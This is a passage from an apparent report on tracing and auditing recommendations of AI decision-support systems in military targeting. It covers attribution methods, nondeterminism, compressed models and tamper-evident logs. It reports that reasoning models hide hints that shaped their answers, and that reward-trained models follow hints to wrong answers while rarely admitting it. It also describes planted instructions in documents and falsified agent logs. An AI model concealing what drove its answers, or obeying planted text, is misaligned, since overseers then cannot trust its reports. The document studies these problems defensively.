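2. It removes each sentence with a 50 per cent chance and calculates how likely the model now is to give its original answer. It repeats this step, typically 32 times, with a new random selection each time.
3. It fits a formula that predicts this likelihood by adding up a weight for each sentence that was present. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.
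4. The weight of each sentence becomes its score.

In one example, 32 removals were enough to find the two main sentences among 98. The researchers tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using two language models. They checked each result by deleting the sentences with the highest scores, which should make the original answer much less likely. ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives. One of these was attention, the internal numbers that determine how strongly a model connects one word with another. Attention worked almost as well with one model but poorly with the other, so a screen that highlights words by attention can mislead its user.

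The method can also help reveal hidden instructions in documents. In tests where such an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. A person would still have to recognise the top-ranked sentence as an attack.

This analysis takes about 32 times as much computing as the original answer. If a vehicle's computer needs 20 seconds for an answer, the analysis would take about 11 minutes. A headquarters with more computers could do the runs in parallel. In either place, the analysis could wait until somebody questions an answer.

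Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to become less accurate when many sources contain the same information, because the answer then changes only if all of them are missing. In the warehouse example, with the image and radio message always present, the best-fitting formula would give the human report and the database record equal weights. It would predict a score of about 0.82 without one of them and 0.56 without both, while the true scores are 0.90 and 0.40.

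More copies of a claim make this worse. If five reports repeat it, a random selection leaves out all five only once in 32 runs on average. Each copy would get about a sixteenth of the claim's full effect, and the method might round that share down to zero. An opponent who plants the same false report five times could therefore be harder to find than one who plants it once. The researchers suggest keeping a few removals out of the fitting and checking whether the formula predicts their effects correctly. If it doesn't, the staff should not rely on the scores.

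Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. If one sentence names an officer and the next begins with "he", deleting the first may make "he" appear to refer to someone else. Removing whole reports avoids most of these errors but gives less precise results.

### Influence functions

Sometimes the model still calls the building a depot after investigators have removed every document about it. The claim must then come from the question, the instructions or the model's weights. If it comes from the weights, the investigators have to look for its source in the training data.

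They could in theory remove a training example and train the model again, but this would cost far too much to repeat for millions of examples. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

change in loss after removal ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

- n is the number of training examples.
- θ is the list of the trained model's weights.
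- z is the training example to be removed, and z_test is the answer under investigation.
- L is the loss, a number that is larger the worse the model does on an example.
- ∇L is the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change with a small increase in each weight. The raised T turns this list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the gradients of the average training loss change as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into the distance the weights would move.

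For example, suppose a model with only one weight learns the average of 100 delivery times and predicts that average, 50 minutes, for every delivery. One of the training deliveries took 150 minutes, and a new delivery takes 40. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 50 − 40 = 10 for the new delivery and 50 − 150 = −100 for the old one, and H is 1. The formula gives (1/100) × 10 × 1 × (−100) = −10, so removing the 150-minute delivery from the training data should reduce the loss on the new delivery by 10. Retraining without it reduces the loss by about 9.6.

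Large models are much harder to trace. For 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that typical answers did not come from a handful of memorised passages, and that a passage could lose nearly all its influence if its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in 2021 that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones.

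Investigators can use influence scores to decide which training examples to read first, but the scores can't prove that any one example caused a wrong recommendation. Copies can also mask each other's influence, as the two documents did in the warehouse example. If 1,000 web pages repeat a false claim about a town, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score.

### Matching text with OLMoTrace

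OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses a simpler method. It finds the longest passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training text, keeps those least likely to occur by chance, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of words or parts of words, usually within a few seconds.

This could help if a model described the warehouse in the exact words of an old web page. Investigators could open the page, see who wrote it, and look for other answers that used the same words. Exact matching would not find the source of a claim that the model had rephrased, and a common phrase may match a document that had no effect on the answer. The developers warn against treating the matches as causes.

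OLMoTrace also requires access to the complete training text. It works with the institute's own OLMo models because the institute publishes their data. Developers of the leading commercial models generally do not, so a force that buys one can't run such a search without the supplier's help. Influence functions have the same limitation and also require the model's weights.

### Citations

Many language models cite documents in their answers, and staff can check these citations immediately. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four search engines that used language models and asked people to compare the answers with the cited pages. About 75 per cent of the citations supported the sentences they were attached to, and citations fully supported only about 52 per cent of all sentences. Those products are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of present systems.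 But a force can repeat the test with its own reports, and it should count both missing and wrong citations.

A correct citation doesn't show why the model gave its answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that cause the model to make it. A model may answer "depot" because of the database record and then cite the human report, which contains the same claim. Jonas Wallat and colleagues called this post-rationalisation in a 2024 paper and reported that up to 57 per cent of citations in their experiment did not reflect how the model reached its answer.

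Staff can learn more by combining a check of the citation with a removal test:

| Does the cited report support the claim? | Does the answer change without it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model used the report |
| Yes | No | Another document contains the same claim, or the model learned it in training |
| No | Yes | The model misread the report, or the report contains hidden instructions |
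| No | No | The citation has little to do with the answer |

The case in the third row is easy to miss. If a model misreads "former depot" as "depot", a search for supporting documents may find nothing, but a removal test can lead directly to the misread sentence. The case in the second row needs follow-up because the other document may be a copy of the cited report.

### Written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps look like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, and a staff officer can read them without special tools. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tests whether the steps are complete.

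The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were remarks that a professor favoured a certain answer, and others placed the answer in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

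They then trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most settings it mentioned them in its reasoning in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Rewarding the model for its answers therefore did not make its reasoning a reliable record of how it reached them.

The models could answer many of these questions without working through the steps, so they could also leave out the hint. A harder problem, such as planning the movement of 40 trucks over damaged bridges, may force a model to write down more of what it uses. Both models are also old now, but there is no good reason to assume the problem has disappeared, since OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

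A force could test its AI-DSS in the same way, by asking about the warehouse once normally and once with the added sentence "the commander believes this is a depot". If the answer changed from "unclear" to "depot" but the written reasoning mentioned only trucks and radio traffic, the staff would know that the reasoning had left out what changed the answer. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it also works with a commercial model.

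Written reasoning is still useful when people can check part of it. If the model adds up fuel deliveries incorrectly, an officer can find the error in the steps. What the reasoning leaves out is much weaker evidence, because the commander's opinion could have affected the recommendation without being mentioned.

### What a replay requires

Removal tests depend on investigators first being able to reproduce the original answer. If the model's answer varies between runs, a change after removing a report may have nothing to do with the report. Investigators therefore need more than a copy of the question for replay, which means running the same model again on the same inputs.

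| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact file of weights, with its hash | Investigators test a newer model |
| The compression method and number of bits | The headquarters' full model replaces the vehicle's small one |
| The complete prompt, including instructions the user doesn't see | A changed instruction leads to a different answer |
| The retrieved documents, in their original order | The document store has changed since the decision |
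| The settings, such as temperature, random seed and maximum length | The model chooses its words differently |
| The versions of all software | An update changes the order of calculations |
| The type and number of processors | Another chip rounds numbers differently |

The prompt may contain text that software inserted automatically. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran over two calendar days, the change of date alone produced differences of up to 37.6 per cent that looked like a hardware problem. An investigator who replays a recommendation three weeks later would face the same problem unless the software used the stored date.

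### Different answers at temperature zero

At each step, a language model scores every possible next token (a piece of text). The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the software always takes the one with the highest score. Even at zero, the same question often produces different answers in practice, although it should always produce the same one.

The difference starts with rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions, and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first.

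Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes changes in the order of addition mainly to the number of questions a server processes together. Servers combine questions from several users into a batch to save time, and the software divides the calculations differently for large and small batches. An officer's answer can therefore depend on how many colleagues ask something at the same moment, even though the content of their questions doesn't affect it.

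The lab asked a model with 235 billion weights to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a small change in wording can lead to a very different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with a smaller model. Its answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but usually had little in common after the first difference.

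The lab's solution makes the software add the numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, the normal software took 26 seconds, the first version of the fix took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60 per cent longer than normal.

A recommendation may be easier to replay on a vehicle's computer than on a headquarters server. If the vehicle's computer answers one question at a time, the batch size never changes. A busy headquarters server may process several questions in one batch, so an investigator who repeats a question alone at night may get a different answer from the one an officer saw during an attack.

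### The cost of identical answers

Slower software is a serious problem when staff need advice within minutes. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 users. When one user required a repeatable answer, the server had to use a slower method for the whole batch, which cut its output to 415 tokens a second and made the other ten users wait longer.

Their alternative generates text at full speed and then checks it. The software recalculates a short section of the answer in a batch of fixed size. If the tokens match, it releases them. If not, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Only requests that must be repeatable need the check, so a force could require it for strike recommendations and omit it for weather summaries.

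*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the batch size constant. Its software processes each new question separately, then fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries while it generates the answers. In one test, a single generation step took 19 milliseconds with normal software, 88 with software that fixes the order of addition for every batch size, and 33 with CoRun. Overall, CoRun processed 15 to 324 per cent more work than the existing repeatable method. Repeatability still slows a server, but these figures make the slowdown look much more manageable than it did in 2025.

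CoRun guarantees the same answer only if the weights, settings, hardware, software and division of work among processors all stay the same. A force often can't meet the hardware condition, because the original vehicle may have burned or the investigators may have newer processors.

Cooper and colleagues tested whether changing the processor changes a model's answers by running three models at temperature zero on three types of Nvidia chip, using four sets of questions. Depending on the model and question set, between 31 and 100 per cent of the answers differed between at least one pair of chips. An existing method that calculates with more digits reduced this to at most 0.51 per cent. Their own software, which also fixes the order of addition in most of the model, left one difference across the 12 combinations of model and question set. It ran up to three times as fast as the existing method,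 but they have not tested it on chips from other manufacturers.

These percentages count any difference in the text, so they overstate the number of different recommendations. In the one case that remained, the wording changed but the final answer did not. For an AI-DSS, investigators should record separately whether the recommendation, the score and the wording match. Differences in the recommendation can still matter a great deal. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), cited by Cooper and colleagues, found that accuracy on a difficult mathematics test varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 combinations of chips and batch sizes.

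*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and for keeping the variation in a model's answers. Its argument has some force here, because a single repeatable answer can hide how close the decision was. If 990 of 1,000 varied runs return "depot", the recommendation is stable, but if only 520 do, the staff should treat the question as open, even if the official version returns "depot" every time. An investigation needs an exact replay to establish what the officer saw, and varied runs to find out how easily she could have seen something else.

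### A vehicle and a headquarters

A brigade's vehicle and its headquarters may run versions of one model with different levels of compression, which can disagree even if they are equally accurate. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compared an 8-bit and a 6-bit version of a model with 1.7 billion weights on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit version got 67.5 per cent right and the 6-bit version 67.6 per cent, but they gave different answers to 9.8 per cent of the questions. The differences grew quickly with stronger compression:

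| Smaller version | Correct answers | Answers that differ from the 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| 5 bits | 65.1% | 18.5% |
| 4 bits, with finer rounding groups | 60.8% | 27.8% |

These models were very small, and the researchers used a simple rounding method, so the figures are probably worse than those for a well-compressed large model. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found changes in 3 to 8 per cent of answers for a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits. That rate is lower, but it still matters if a division uses the system thousands of times a day.

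*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves mathematically that average accuracy can't rule out such differences. Two versions that each get 67.5 per cent right could disagree on as many as 65 per cent of the questions, if they never got the same question wrong. The brigade therefore has to compare the answers one by one.

Most changes affect close decisions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied compressed models that score and compare pairs of answers. It describes the chance of a changed decision with this formula:

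P(change) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

Here m is the margin by which the full model scores one option above the other, σ is the typical size of the error that compression adds to this margin, and Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed error is large enough to reverse it. The chance of a reversal is about 16 per cent if the margin equals the typical error, and about 2 per cent if it is twice as large. In 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 89 per cent of changes involved margins smaller than twice the typical error. An AI-DSS that shows when "depot" only narrowly beats "clinic" would therefore warn staff about most cases in which another version might give a different recommendation.

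Khan and T found almost no benefit in running both versions and treating any disagreement as a sign of error. When they took one wrong and one right answer at random, the disagreement score ranked the wrong one as more doubtful 76.6 per cent of the time. The 8-bit model's own uncertainty did so 76.7 per cent of the time, without an extra run. Asking the same model again with the answer options in a different order worked better, at 80.9 per cent.

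Investigators also shouldn't attribute every difference to compression, because a restart, another batch or different software can change a model's answers too. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes research that counts only the changes beyond these. If two runs of the headquarters' model disagree on 2 questions in 100, and the vehicle's model disagrees with the headquarters' model on 10, compression accounts for roughly eight of the ten.

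Investigators who replay a question on the wrong version of a model could accuse someone falsely. Suppose the vehicle's 6-bit model recommended the warehouse as a depot, and an officer approved a strike. If investigators replay the question on the 8-bit model and get "clinic", they might conclude that the officer ignored the system or that someone altered the log. They can avoid this mistake if the force has kept every compressed version it sent to its units and the log records which version produced each answer. An 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits takes up about 4 gigabytes, so ten versions would fit on a 64-gigabyte memory stick.

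### People can't replay their judgement either

An experienced officer might object that these demands unfairly hold an AI-DSS to a higher standard than the human analysts armed forces already rely on. Nobody can recreate the conditions in which an analyst made a judgement, including the same reports and the same tiredness, to see whether she would make it again. Her explanation afterward may also leave out what influenced her, much as a model's written reasoning does.

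The objection is a good argument against banning every system that can't reproduce its answers word for word. That ban could leave a brigade with no advice for a small gain in an investigation that may never happen. The objection is a weaker argument against storing the information needed for a replay, because much of it is already in the computer when the system gives its answer.

An AI-DSS can also spread an error much further than one analyst can. If an analyst habitually trusts old records, her colleagues may catch it, and it affects only the cases she handles, but a model with the same fault may run in 200 vehicles at once. However, an investigator can rerun the model without the false report as many times as necessary, whereas the analyst can't forget the report and judge the warehouse again, because she now knows what happened there.

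Tracing a recommendation matters most while a campaign continues. Suppose a replay shows that one false report led the system to identify a clinic as a depot, and the provenance graph lists 300 other recommendations that used the same report. At 20 seconds each, a single computer could rerun all 300 without that report in an hour and 40 minutes, and the staff could begin with the targets not yet struck.

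## Keeping records that can be trusted after an attack

A replay can mislead investigators if somebody has changed the stored inputs. An intruder who planted a false report in a brigade's AI-DSS has good reason to delete the log entry that shows where the report came from, and an officer who ignored a warning may want to delete the record of it. In an ordinary log file, anyone with administrator rights can do this without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such changes later, although it doesn't prevent them.

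### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry carries the hash of the one before. For the warehouse, the log might contain four entries:

1. 10:02: The system retrieved the database record from 2017.
2. 10:03: The model gave the warehouse a score of 0.90.
3. 10:03: The screen displayed a warning about the record's age.
4. 10:07: The commander approved the strike.

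The software calculates a hash for each entry from its text and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If somebody deletes the warning, the hash stored with the approval no longer matches, because the software calculated it from the warning's hash.

An intruder who controls the computer can get around this by recalculating every later hash, which takes less than a second for thousands of entries. The new chain omits the warning and contains no errors, so the change can be detected only if someone else has kept a hash from the original. If the division received h₄ at 10:10, the brigade can't produce a log that ends in h₄ but lacks the warning.

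The newest entry in a hash-chained log is the easiest to change without detection, because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events from a simulated AI agent. The hash chain revealed the changes at nine positions but not at the end of the log.

### Merkle trees

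A chain is also slow to check, because an inspector verifying an old entry needs all the hashes between that entry and the last one. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. For the four entries above, the software calculates four hashes, A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get the root. Changing any entry changes the root.

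To prove that the warning was in the log, the brigade sends the inspector the warning's text and the hashes D and AB. The inspector hashes the text to get C, combines it with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the root he already has. He doesn't need to see the other three entries, which may be secret.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach compared the two methods for a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was in the log could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree. Over a radio link of 9,600 bits a second, sending 800 megabytes would take more than a week, and sending 3 kilobytes would take 2.5 seconds.

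### Outside witnesses

A witness outside the brigade has to keep the roots. The witness signs each root and stores it with its time of arrival, but doesn't need the log's contents. According to transparency.dev, a site about verifiable logs, witnesses check that a log only grows and work together to ensure everyone sees the same version.

The second check matters because a compromised computer could keep two logs. It might send the division a log with the warning and the corps a log without it, and each would be valid on its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked logs this way at ten positions. Hash chains and Merkle trees detected none of the forks, while comparison with roots stored elsewhere detected all ten.

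A witness must also ask for proof that each new version of the log contains the old one. Crosby and Wallach's tree keeps this proof small too, but they warn that a computer can falsify an entry without risk of detection if that entry is certain never to be audited. A brigade therefore gains very little by sending roots to a division that never checks them.

The choice of witness depends on whom the investigators have to trust. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log within the operator's trust domain may reveal tampering but still requires people to trust the operator. If one command runs both the AI-DSS and the witness, it could replace both sets of records after a mistaken strike. An inspector general or another service could hold the roots instead.

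Bindschaedler and colleagues store theirs on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain together. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. A blockchain is useful when two parties have not agreed on a witness beforehand, but a force can choose its witness in advance and would probably not want to publish when its headquarters was busy.

### What a valid log can miss

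Even with honest witnesses, a log can pass every check and still give a false or incomplete account.

| Event | What the check reveals |
|---|---|
| Someone alters or deletes an entry covered by a witnessed root | The root no longer matches |
| Someone changes entries written since the last witnessed root | Often nothing |
| The software never logs an event | Nothing |
| The software writes a false entry | Nothing |
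| A shell destroys the only copy of the log | The root shows that a log existed, but nobody can read it |

Sending roots more often leaves fewer entries unprotected. If the brigade sends one every ten minutes, most recently at 10:20, an intruder who takes over at 10:27 can rewrite at most seven minutes of earlier entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this window grows whenever the witness is unreachable, so jamming can help an intruder hide what he did.

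A method that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published in the 1990s protects older entries even without a link. The brigade's computer and the division start with the same secret key. For each entry, the computer uses the current key to calculate a code, then replaces the key with its hash and deletes the old key. Nobody can calculate a key from its hash, so an intruder who finds the current key can't produce valid codes for earlier entries. The division still has the first key, so it can calculate all the codes itself.

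The intruder can still delete the end of the log. To detect this, the division needs a recent count of entries. If the brigade reported 412 entries at 10:20 and later hands over a log with 390, at least 22 are missing.

### A second record of the same events

Omissions and false entries need a different defence, because the log's hashes are correct from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in programs that run AI agents. These programs pass messages between the model and its tools and also write the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one program and made it falsify its log in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in the other 14. The hash chain was valid in all 28.

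Software that no one has tampered with can have the same fault. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, omitted some of the model's tool requests from its logs in 19 of 28 runs. When the model made several requests at once, the program rejected them and recorded neither the requests nor the rejection. The logs looked complete and contained no false entries.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked three AI models whether someone had altered them. One of the more reliable models flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals. People flagged 37 per cent and 10 per cent, respectively.

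A second log, recorded outside the program, worked much better. It captured the traffic between the program and the model, and the researchers compared it with the first log. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The test used coding tasks, and the researchers controlled the second log. An intruder who controls both logs could make them agree.

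*Right to History* (2026) has the operating system record an agent's actions in a Merkle tree, so the agent does not keep its own record. It also describes earlier work on computers with a protected memory where entries can be added but not changed. A group of computers can usually reach agreement only if fewer than a third of them send false messages. With this memory, the group can tolerate nearly half, because no computer can send conflicting messages without leaving proof.

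For an AI-DSS, the second record could come from the artillery unit's computer. A force might claim that a person approved every target the AI-DSS sent to the guns in March. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that people can check such a claim only if it specifies in advance the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The result is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

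If the AI-DSS sent 213 targets and a complete approval log contains 212 approvals, each for a different target, the log contradicts the claim that every target was approved. If part of the log is missing, it may be impossible to decide whether the claim is true, because the missing part could have contained the last approval. One proven exception contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that no target went to the guns by an unrecorded route. Zhao's examples, which are about emails, were invented for teaching, so they explain the method but don't test it.

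Zhao also distinguishes a click in the agent's interface from an approval that a separate server records with the exact details of the action. For a strike, those details should include the coordinates. Otherwise, an intruder could change the coordinates after the commander approved the strike but before the message reached the guns. Even a perfect record wouldn't show what the commander understood when approving the strike.

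### Logs from disconnected devices

A vehicle that has lost its link can keep its own chain and send a root when contact returns. Until then, it can exchange roots with nearby vehicles over short-range radio, so that a neighbour acts as a temporary witness. If the vehicle burns, the root the neighbour holds proves which log is genuine, but the log's contents survive only if the log was copied elsewhere.

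The computing requirements are modest. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) recommends Merkle trees for small devices with limited memory and intermittent links, where a blockchain would depend too much on the network. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a system that needs about 8 kilobytes per device per hour on a trusted server. The system can detect tampering with logs that a device has not yet sent, even if an intruder later takes over the device.

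That system depends on all clocks agreeing to within a few seconds, which they may not do during an attack. An ordinary computer clock drifts by about a second a day, and a false satellite signal can suddenly shift it by minutes. A small clock error can change what investigators conclude about a commander.

Suppose the division marks the warehouse as a clinic at 10:09, and a cut-off vehicle logs a strike approval at 10:12 by its own clock. These times don't establish which event came first, although they make it look as if the commander ignored the change. The vehicle's clock was correct at its last contact at 08:00 and five minutes fast when contact returned at noon. If it drifted in only one direction, it was between zero and five minutes fast at the time of the approval, so the true time was between 10:07 and 10:12.

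Hashes can help establish the order of events. Each message from the division should carry the latest hash from the division's log, and the vehicle should store that hash in its next entry. If the vehicle's log contains the hash of the clinic message before the approval, the vehicle had received the message by then. If the hash appears only after noon, the commander probably could not have known. Whether he could have known matters more for his responsibility than the exact minute.

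The force should keep each device's chain unchanged when it merges the logs. Software can build a combined timeline from copies, identifying each event by device name and entry number. Where neither hashes nor clocks show the order of events, the timeline should mark it as unknown, because guessing from the recorded times could create a false sequence that later readers treat as fact.

Two different entries with the same device name and number need an investigation. Somebody may have rewritten the log, or a technician may have restored the device from an old backup. The device should therefore start a new chain after every restoration and record the last hash of the old one.

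### The memo on the Army's prototype

The first version of NGC2, the US Army's new command network, lacked even records much simpler than these. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo describing the prototype as a "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) quotes the memo: "we cannot see what users are doing".

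Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system did not log what users did. An intruder with one stolen account could have read everything, and investigators would have had no record of what he had read. The memo warned that an opponent might gain lasting access without being detected.

Another problem was that the Army had not assessed the security of some applications from other companies. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

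Anduril, which led the prototype's development, replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, one of its partners, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. Palantir's statement doesn't contradict the memo, which criticized the whole system, including software from other companies.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the memo had helped his staff rank and reduce the risks. In early October he told Reuters that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) has a more confident headline than Garciga's statement supports. Garciga said the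 Army had put "mitigations in place", which can reduce a risk without removing it. In these published remarks, he did not say whether the system now logged users' actions.

The Army has since described more checks. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for signs of an intrusion. Such monitoring requires some record of what applications do, but this doesn't show that the Army can reconstruct what a particular user saw.

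In June 2026, the Army put Anduril, still working with Palantir, in charge of NGC2's common data layer (U.S. Army, 2026). GAO reported in August that the Army's testers plan to review the system's vulnerabilities and assess its survivability against new threats in future trials. The memo is therefore good evidence about the September 2025 prototype but weak evidence about the system units are receiving now.

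### The cost of records under attack

A commander might object that a unit under attack has better uses for its radio than sending records to investigators. The argument has four premises:

1. A record that allows a replay is much larger than the recommendation.
2. Making, storing and sending the record uses bandwidth, radio emissions, storage and time.
3. All four are scarce during an attack.
4. Whatever the record uses is no longer available for advice.

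If all four are true, a more traceable system gives less advice when the staff need it most.

A replay needs the full prompt and the retrieved documents, so a record might take up 200 kilobytes, or 2,000 times as much as a 100-byte message with a location and score. At that size, a unit with 5,000 recommendations a day would produce 1 gigabyte of records a day. The table shows how long various parts of the records would take to send over a 9,600-bit-per-second radio link, ignoring delays and lost messages.

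| What the unit sends | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 records | 1 gigabyte | 9.6 days |
| One complete record | 200 kilobytes | 2 min 47 s |
| A 32-byte hash of every record | 160 kilobytes | 2 min 13 s |
| A Merkle proof for one record | 416 bytes | 0.35 seconds |
| One Merkle root for all the records | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds |

The proof takes 416 bytes because a tree with 5,000 entries has 13 levels above them, and each level adds a 32-byte hash.

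Sending every record is impossible because each day's records would take more than nine days to transmit. Long transmissions would also help the opponent find the unit. Two receivers in different places can locate a transmitter by comparing the directions its signal comes from, and a longer transmission gives them more time to do so. DefenseScoop (2026) describes NGC2 as central to the Army's effort to make command posts smaller and harder to detect.

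But during the attack the unit only needs to send roots, not complete records. With a signature, a counter and a time, a root might take up 120 bytes, which the radio can send in a tenth of a second. One root every ten minutes adds up to less than 15 seconds of transmission a day. If even this is too much for a unit that must stay silent, it can store its roots until it moves.

Storage and computing time are rarely scarce. A year of records at this rate would take 365 gigabytes, which fits on a small disk. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for each event in their log. If every recommendation produced 20 events, logging would take about five seconds of computing and 51 megabytes of storage a day. They used an ordinary Apple computer and mostly artificial data, so a hot, overloaded computer in a vehicle might do worse, but it would have to be hundreds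 of times slower before the staff noticed.

A badly designed log can still stop the AI-DSS from giving advice. If the AI-DSS waits for a witness to confirm each entry before it displays a recommendation, an opponent can shut it down by jamming the witness. If the software stops when the log fills the disk, an intruder could shut it down by filling the log with meaningless events. The AI-DSS should write to its own disk first and contact the witness later. When space runs short, it should discard routine entries before it discards records of strike approvals, and log how many entries it discarded.

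The premises therefore fail for hashes and roots but hold for the contents of the records. Investigators can use a root to check a record but not to reconstruct it, so a force that sends only roots may lose the only copy of a record. It can reduce this risk by also sending selected records or parts of them. If 20 of the 5,000 recommendations lead to strikes, their complete records take about 56 minutes to send. Sending a 5-kilobyte list of sources for each takes 83 seconds in total, which a unit can often manage even in bad conditions. Investigators can't replay a recommendation from its list of sources, but the lists preserve much of what they would need after a mistaken strike.

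### Faster recovery

Records can also improve survivability, which includes recovery after an attack. Suppose the staff learn that an intruder has been adding false reports through one account since morning. Without records of which reports each recommendation used, they have to check all 5,000 of the day's recommendations. At five minutes each, 20 people would need almost 21 hours. If an index shows that only 150 recommendations used reports from that account, the same people can finish in less than 40 minutes.

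The records also let technicians clean the document store without restoring an old backup, which would erase the newer true reports. If the log shows that 12 of 3,000 new documents came from the intruder's account, technicians can delete those 12 and keep the rest.

Suppose keeping records reduces the number of recommendations the unit receives by 1 per cent, or 50 a day, and nobody can rely on the AI-DSS after an attack until the staff have finished checking. Records then save about 20 hours after each such attack, or about 4,200 recommendations. By this rough calculation, they are worth keeping if such attacks happen more often than about once every 84 days. If the reduction is only 0.1 per cent, which seems more realistic for local storage and occasional roots, one attack every 840 days is enough.

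These figures are invented, and the benefit depends on whether the log is accurate. An intruder who controlled the server may have recorded some of his documents under honest officers' names. Witnessed roots protect entries made before the break-in, but the staff have to check later ones against a second record, such as the network's list of connections. The log's format also affects how easily they can find the right entry. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a text search for one safety check returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search of structured fields returned only the relevant one.

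Keeping records is hardest to justify in the first minutes of an attack, when people may die if a single warning is late and nobody has time to read a log. It becomes easier to justify over the following hours and days, so a unit can limit delays to warnings and still keep full records by recording everything locally at once and sending most of it only when the link improves.

### Wiping a device before capture

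When opponents are about to capture a vehicle, the crew should make its records unreadable, because they may name informants and planned targets. But the same records may be the only evidence of why the unit struck a building that morning.

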